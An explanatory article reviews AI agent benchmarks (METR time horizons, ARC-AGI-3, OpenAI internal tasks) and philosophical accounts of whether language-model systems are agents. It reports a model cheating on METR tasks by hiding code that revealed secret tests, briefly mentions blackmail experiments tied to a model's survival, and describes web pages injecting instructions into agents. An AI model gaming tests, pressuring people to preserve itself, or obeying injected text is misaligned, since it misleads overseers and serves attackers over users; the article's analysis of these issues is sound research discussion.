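The first five estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March, so its current figures for these models may differ somewhat. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Opus 4.6.

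| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

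METR estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less certain, as a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

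Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its task set includes too few tasks that the best models fail. In the January version of the set, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. By February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

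Long tasks also give an agent more chances to exploit the test. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct runtime. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three horizons from the same runs:

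| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The cheating does show that the model can act on the effects of its outputs, since it had to send something, read what came back and use it. But it was learning about the scoring rather than the task. More feedback makes an agent more useful only if that feedback is a good measure of what the user wants.

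*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. In one, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Judgement is hard to test by trial and error because nothing like a failing test shows whether a research idea is good.

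A model and its runtime, which METR calls a scaffold, produce these results together, whichever one is called the agent. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability.

METR's February comparison tested how much a more elaborate runtime helps. The simplest of the four runtimes was the plain ReAct loop. Triframe adds an adviser before each action, generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them. Claude Code and Codex are commercial products with longer instructions and more sophisticated tools. Claude Code beat ReAct with Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamples, and Codex beat Triframe with GPT-5 in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was significant. All four runtimes let the model act and read the results, so the comparison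 doesn't show how well the models would have done without feedback.

The quality of the observations matters too. METR (January 2026) notes that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A terminal returns results as text, which language models handle better than any other input.

### Games without instructions

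Coding agents can draw on a great deal of knowledge from training, but such knowledge helps much less in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what each control does and how to win. The score also reflects how many actions the player needs compared with people. When it launched the benchmark, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored under 1 per cent.

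In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A model has to discover the rules of each game by playing it, so it could not get these scores by reciting what it already knew. This makes the results better evidence of learning from the effects of actions than success at a familiar kind of coding task.

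They also show how much the runtime can matter, since the adapted setup raised the same model's score by about 30 points. METR's finding that commercial runtimes made little difference is compatible with this, because METR compared a few runtimes that all worked reasonably well for coding. Performance in an unfamiliar game may depend much more on how the runtime presents the screen and preserves what the model has learned from earlier moves. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), so Astra's perfect score doesn't show that Astra is the better player under equal conditions.

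### Research tasks at OpenAI

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and fixed scoring. OpenAI has also measured how its agents do on work from its own researchers. In October 2026, the agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

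The average combines very different success rates. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Both kinds of work provide feedback, so access to results alone can't explain the difference. The agent also has to know which results matter and how to respond to them.

The success rate reflects both the model and everything around it. OpenAI's agents work with the company's own tools and computers, and researchers choose which tasks to give them. The models, the runtime and the tasks could all have changed between March and October. The agents also use a lot of computing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher.

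These figures are much lower than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the lengths of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. The lengths he inferred for METR's kind of task were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. This comparison somewhat overstates the conflict, because he extrapolated the METR figures from other benchmark scores rather than measuring them. But METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, which often depends on conversations and background knowledge that a new hire wouldn't have.

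Hong (2026) describes another such test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. In September, OpenAI said its agents had reached the level of a "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing.

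## Whether the resulting systems are agents

Computer scientists call almost any system an agent if it perceives its environment and acts on it. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, point out that an electric door interacts with its environment too. Philosophers usually require more, though they disagree about how much. Three cases help to compare their accounts:

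- A pretrained model continues the text "So long and thanks for".
- A reasoning model without tools proves that *n*³ − *n* is always divisible by 6.
- A model with a terminal fixes the Fibonacci function and reruns the tests until they pass.

| What an agent has to do | Pretrained model | Reasoning model | Model in a tool loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act differently if its actions had different effects | No | Only if someone tells it about the change | Yes |
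| Have beliefs and desires | Probably not | Perhaps, during one response | Yes, on many theories |
| Form new goals from its own history | No | No | Partly |
| Produce or sustain itself | No | No | No |

The requirements get roughly stricter from top to bottom. The philosophers and researchers who proposed them didn't discuss all three cases, so several answers extend their definitions to new systems.

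### Adapting to the effects of actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

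Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it aimed for with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

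If the mouse heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that *q* is 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should head left. The same happens if the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, because the mouse should then aim left to slide right. A system passes the test if its choices follow such changes once it has been able to learn about them, for example through repeated trials.

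A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is part of an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because it no longer changes.

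Language models also adapt differently in training and in use. In pretraining, the network's guesses have no influence on the text that follows. Training would go the same way if the network's words affected readers differently, though a different scoring rule would produce a different network. Reinforcement learning does respond to the effects of a model's outputs. For example, if the program that checks the model's answers started to reward Roman numerals, the model would learn to write them.

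The weights stay fixed during use in all three cases, so none of the three systems ever changes its policy if a policy is the complete rule for choosing the next token in any context. But one could also describe the mouse as following a fixed rule, which chooses its next move based on everything it has ever experienced. It seems more useful to ask whether a system's behaviour changes once it has had a chance to discover that its actions have different effects. Suppose researchers swapped the left and right controls in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. A model that learned the original controls by trying them could presumably learn the new ones the same way, without any change to its weights.

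The reasoning model can adapt only to what its prompt contains. If the user mentions that a program will reject any proof longer than ten lines, the model will probably keep its proof within that limit, but it can't discover the limit by submitting a long proof and seeing it rejected. The pretrained model's output also depends on its prompt, but doesn't reliably bring about any particular result. For example, if the text describes a clumsy character, a good prediction has the character fail to adapt.

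### Beliefs and desires

People usually explain someone's action by what that person believed and wanted. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) asks whether such explanations are literally true of language agents, which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and goals in plain English. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. A program stores what the resident observes, has the model rate each memory's importance, and feeds the important ones back to the model, which writes a plan for the next day.

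One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers to plan it.

On one popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner had such a disposition. On another, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes good sense as that of a rational agent. It would be hard to explain why this resident had so many separate conversations without mentioning the party. (Dennett adds that the explanation must be better than a purely physical or mechanical one, so that thermometers don't end up with beliefs.)

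Jerry Fodor's theory requires a system to have internal states that mean something and cause behaviour in roughly the way common sense expects of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents meet this condition unusually clearly, because an agent's goal is an English sentence in a file, and the program gives that sentence to the model.

Other theories are less favourable. If desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, a system without consciousness has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so on his theory such a system would be at best a borderline believer. A theory that defines belief by its role in human psychology might also imply that language agents have no beliefs, because their internal workings are so different from ours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that a wide range of theories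 imply that language agents have beliefs and desires.

To count as a system's goal, a sentence in a file also has to influence what the system does. In the blackmail experiments, removing a model's stated concern for its own survival hardly changed its decisions, and a stored goal could have just as little effect. One can test this by editing the goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match.

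The case for attributing beliefs and desires to the agent that fixes the Fibonacci function is about as strong as it is for the party planner. The agent has the user's request in its context, uses test results as information about the code, and keeps editing until the tests pass. A reasoning model has something similar while it works on a proof, since a line such as "*n*(*n* + 1) must be even" has a meaning and can affect later steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that a language model by itself can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. This is still true once the context is gone, but within one response a reasoning model can follow a plan through thousands of tokens.

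The pretrained model has the weakest claim to being an agent. Saying that it wants to predict text explains nothing about its behaviour that saying it predicts text doesn't.

### A history and goals of its own

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want an account of agency that covers cats as well as people, so they don't require an agent to be conscious, or even alive. For them, an agent is a system that things can be up to. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on what it can do, what its environment allows, and what that individual has learned and achieved so far. Its actions then change these conditions.

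Every autonomous system has some goals that its designer or evolution gave it, but an agent also forms new goals while pursuing them. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from others to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open anything it finds.

Other philosophers have proposed treating agency as a matter of degree, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a threshold because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. They write that we rely on machines but don't trust them, whereas we could leave a human-like agent unsupervised. This argument supports a threshold for trustworthiness better than one for agency, since a cat is an agent by their account and people don't trust cats around fragile objects.

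A 2024 paper concluded that existing language-model systems were not yet agents. One example was Coscientist, which received a request for a chemical reaction, searched the web for suitable conditions and ran the reaction in a laboratory. It needed little help, but people had chosen its task and the tools it could use.

The residents of Smallville came closer to being agents, because their plans depended on their own past and their actions became part of that past. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one can argue that the residents are genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues, who created the residents, compared them to animated Disney characters and denied that they had genuine agency. The residents sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up events, so it was unclear whether the design would work outside a small simulated town.

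The Fibonacci agent's history lasts for one episode. Its first edit broke `fib(0)`, and it took that into account in its second edit. If the runtime then discards the context, the next episode starts with the same model and no record of the first, so such an agent is more an example of a type than an individual.

It is harder to say whether this agent forms new goals. Nobody asked it to repair `fib(0)`, which worked at the start, but the repair was obviously a means of getting the tests to pass. The monkey's interest in cracking things open also began as a means of getting food. The account doesn't specify how far a goal has to move from its origin before it counts as new.

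### Systems that sustain themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, defend the most demanding of these accounts, which comes from a tradition that ties the mind to the living body. It has three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least maintains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** some things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs in order to continue.
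- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its own behaviour, and adjusts that behaviour according to those needs.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism continually rebuilds itself and the membrane around it. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because sugar sustains this process and poison disrupts it, and the bacterium changes direction accordingly. Norms can also come from a self-sustaining network of habits, as when someone struggles to write a good paper because being a philosopher is part of who they are.

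Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. People and machines outside it keep it running. Its developers chose the formula that sets its training goal, and it doesn't deteriorate if it answers badly. On the third condition, they concede that although a model normally just reacts to a prompt, it partly shapes what it will respond to next when its own output returns as input, especially in an agent system. They don't think this is enough for agency without the other two conditions.

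They write that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. This is out of date, because reasoning models often interrupt themselves and correct planted errors without any cue. The main argument doesn't depend on this claim, since a model that corrects a sum still has nothing to lose by getting the sum wrong.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an agent must have something at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models easily count as agents on theories that define the mind by how it processes information. Their own account has the advantage of explaining why sugar is good for a bacterium, whereas passing the tests is good for the Fibonacci agent only in the sense that a user asked for it. But a system can pursue a goal that comes from someone else. An accountant who files a client's tax return is acting on the client's goal, and can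 do so well or badly regardless of the accountant's own needs.

A language-model system might come closer to the kind of agency that rests on habits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Voyager, which plays Minecraft and keeps a library of instructions for making each new item. It can then use each set of instructions as a single step in making more complex items, so its past activity makes further activity possible. However, the library doesn't decay when Voyager stops playing, so the system still doesn't have to act to continue.

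Barandiaran and Almendros propose that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton". They distinguish a machine's operations, which people interpret as having a purpose, from an agent's actions, which have a purpose for the agent. By this distinction, summarising a report is an action when a person does it but an operation when ChatGPT does. ChatGPT's text has the structure of purposeful writing because people wrote the training text for their own purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros also call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", though they don't mean to belittle it. They think that dismissing such systems as simple statistical machines leads people to underestimate their risks and benefits.

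### Simulating an agent and being one

A pretrained model can write a smuggler's plans without having any plans itself. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) explains this by comparing such a model to the laws of physics, which determine how a world and the people in it develop from a starting state without sharing anyone's aims. Similarly, a prompt provides a starting state, and the model predicts how the text might continue. The characters in the text can pursue goals, but the network isn't any of those characters. For example, the model will write that a villain's scheme fails if that is what would typically happen in that kind of story.

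On this view, a better predictor doesn't necessarily produce more effective agents. It can imitate an expert, but it is also better at imitating a beginner's mistakes. *Simulators* calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis: a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. It quotes David Chalmers, who compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

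The simulator view fits the first case well but reasoning models less well. One argument for it is that a model never generates text during training, so it has no direct incentive in training to influence its own prompt. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning. As janus acknowledges, systems trained by reinforcement learning tend to behave like a single agent with a consistent aim. A reasoning model can still write a story about a student who gets a proof wrong, but it has learned to look for a correct proof when a user asks for one.

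A second reply comes from active inference, a theory of how brains work. According to this theory, an organism can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and what it senses by changing the predictions or by acting to make them come true, as a person who expects to be warm might put on a coat. Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, argue that a simulator already has most of what an active inference system needs. They thought the main thing missing was a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, which they expected developers to provide.

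In their example, a model finds an unusually good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which then become training data. The next round of training strengthens the computation that produced the explanation, because that computation now predicts the data well. The model has made the world more like its predictions without having any goals. Kulveit and rosehadshar also expected models to become more self-aware as this feedback loop tightened, though they labelled this speculative.

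The reply shows that a model doesn't stay a pure simulator once its output affects its later input. But a tool loop differs from the loop in the reply's example. While the Fibonacci agent works, the test results change its context but not its weights, and it isn't rewarded for predicting them correctly.

Active inference also needs a source of goals. In animals, some predictions are hard to revise, such as a body temperature of about 37 degrees, and these act as goals. Without them, a system could make its predictions come true by expecting to fail and then failing. A model with only pretraining could therefore sit in a perfectly good tool loop and play the part of a programmer who gives up. **A closed loop lets a system respond to the effects of its actions, but it doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve.**

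### The model or the model plus its runtime

In the Fibonacci episode, the goal came from the user and reached the model through the runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, from April 2026, asks which parts of an agent's behaviour the trained model controls and which parts the runtime controls. It calls the boundary between them the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division between mind and body, though it makes no claim about minds. In the Fibonacci episode, the division might look like this:

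| Function | People and runtime | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The user states the task, and the developer's instructions limit it | Divides the task into steps |
| Memory | The runtime stores the context and decides what to keep | Chooses what to write down |
| Stopping | The runtime enforces time and token limits | Stops calling tools when it judges the task complete |
| Recovery | The runtime may retry a tool call that didn't go through | Reads the failed test and changes its edit |
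| Permissions | The runtime decides which commands it will run | Can only request a command |

Brains are less cleanly divided, because the parts that predict are densely connected to those that move muscles, store memories and process sensations. In a language agent, the model and the runtime exchange everything as text or structured commands, so developers can record every action and block the dangerous ones. But a small change in how the runtime words its instructions or saves memories can have a large effect on the agent's behaviour, and a badly designed runtime can make a model seem less capable than it is.

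According to the paper, there is a boundary between a model and its runtime whenever outside software manages memory, permissions and retries, whether the model learned by predicting text, by reinforcement learning or by both. Neither the boundary nor the training method can therefore be inferred from the other. A model that learned from the results of its own actions may still depend on the runtime for a record of what it did yesterday. Training only on human text can still produce a model that does useful work in a tool loop, because that text records how people solved problems and corrected their errors.

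Training can still move control from the runtime to the model. A model that practises on long sequences of tool calls can learn when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover from an error. These decisions may previously have needed explicit rules in the runtime. The paper predicts that this shift will continue unless developers deliberately resist it, and that it will improve performance but leave fewer points at which people can see and control what the model does.

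Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the best candidate for the agent in the third case is the model and runtime together, because the model alone never observes what its commands did. Still, the model made nearly all the decisions that mattered in the Fibonacci episode.

There may also be no single right answer. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions using reward predictions from another, the critic. A detailed analysis treats the actor and critic as two agents with different objectives, while a coarser one treats the whole system as one agent.

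Eric Drexler of the University of Oxford accepts the simulator view of pure language models and proposes dividing the work further, among AI systems combined into what he calls an open agency. Some systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and others would carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets and schedules. People would provide the goal. The same model could fill several of these roles, so counting the models wouldn't be a way to count the agents. The combined system could pursue a goal that its component models don't hold, just as a company can pursue a goal that few of its employees care about.

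### Unstable identity and goals

Even if a model and its runtime together act like an agent, it may be unclear whether they are the same agent from one day to the next. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating language agents as normal agents for this reason. They think that any agent first has to meet four conditions:

- An observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
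- It remains the same agent during a session.
- It is still the same agent when someone starts it again.
- Its descriptions, aims and actions don't contradict each other.

According to Perrier and Bennett, four features of language models undermine these conditions. A model keeps no record of earlier conversations. Sampling can produce different responses to the same prompt. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the model's behaviour. Everything the model receives is text, including the description of the agent it is supposed to be.

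Perrier and Bennett don't think that memory files solve the problem of a model's instability, because a stored memory is only more text in the context, and the model may contradict it. Two agents can also share one model and part of their memory, which makes it unclear where one ends and the other begins. Perrier and Bennett suspect that there is no complete cure, because the features that make a model unstable also make it versatile.

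They consider the objection that human agents and corporations vary too. They reply that something stable underlies that variation. A person remains the same person however others describe them, a corporation persists through reliable legal practices, and a conventional program persists through its code.

However, the best reply to their argument is a comparison with corporations. A corporation has no body, its staff can all be replaced, and its identity depends on registers, contracts and accounts. A runtime could maintain a language agent's identity in much the same way, with one memory store, one set of permissions and a log of every action. If outside records can give a corporation a stable identity, then the whole system can have one even if the model itself stores nothing.

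Randomness in the output also matters less if it doesn't change the result. On many METR tasks, for example, a GPT-5 agent either always succeeded or always failed. How much stability an agent needs depends on the job. The Fibonacci agent has to stay coherent for a few minutes, while an agent that manages someone's savings would need to do so for years.

The objection is strongest when it concerns goals. An agent's task, its test results and the web pages it reads all reach the model as text, so a page that contains instructions can lead the agent to pursue an attacker's goal. People can be manipulated too, but they rarely adopt a writer's goals just from looking up information. The markers that show which text comes from the user help only if the model has learned to act on them.

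Perrier and Bennett accept that how much these problems matter is largely an empirical question, and they want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment. Developers could, for example, give an agent the same task in many wordings, with and without a stray instruction hidden in its files, and count how often it pursues a different goal.
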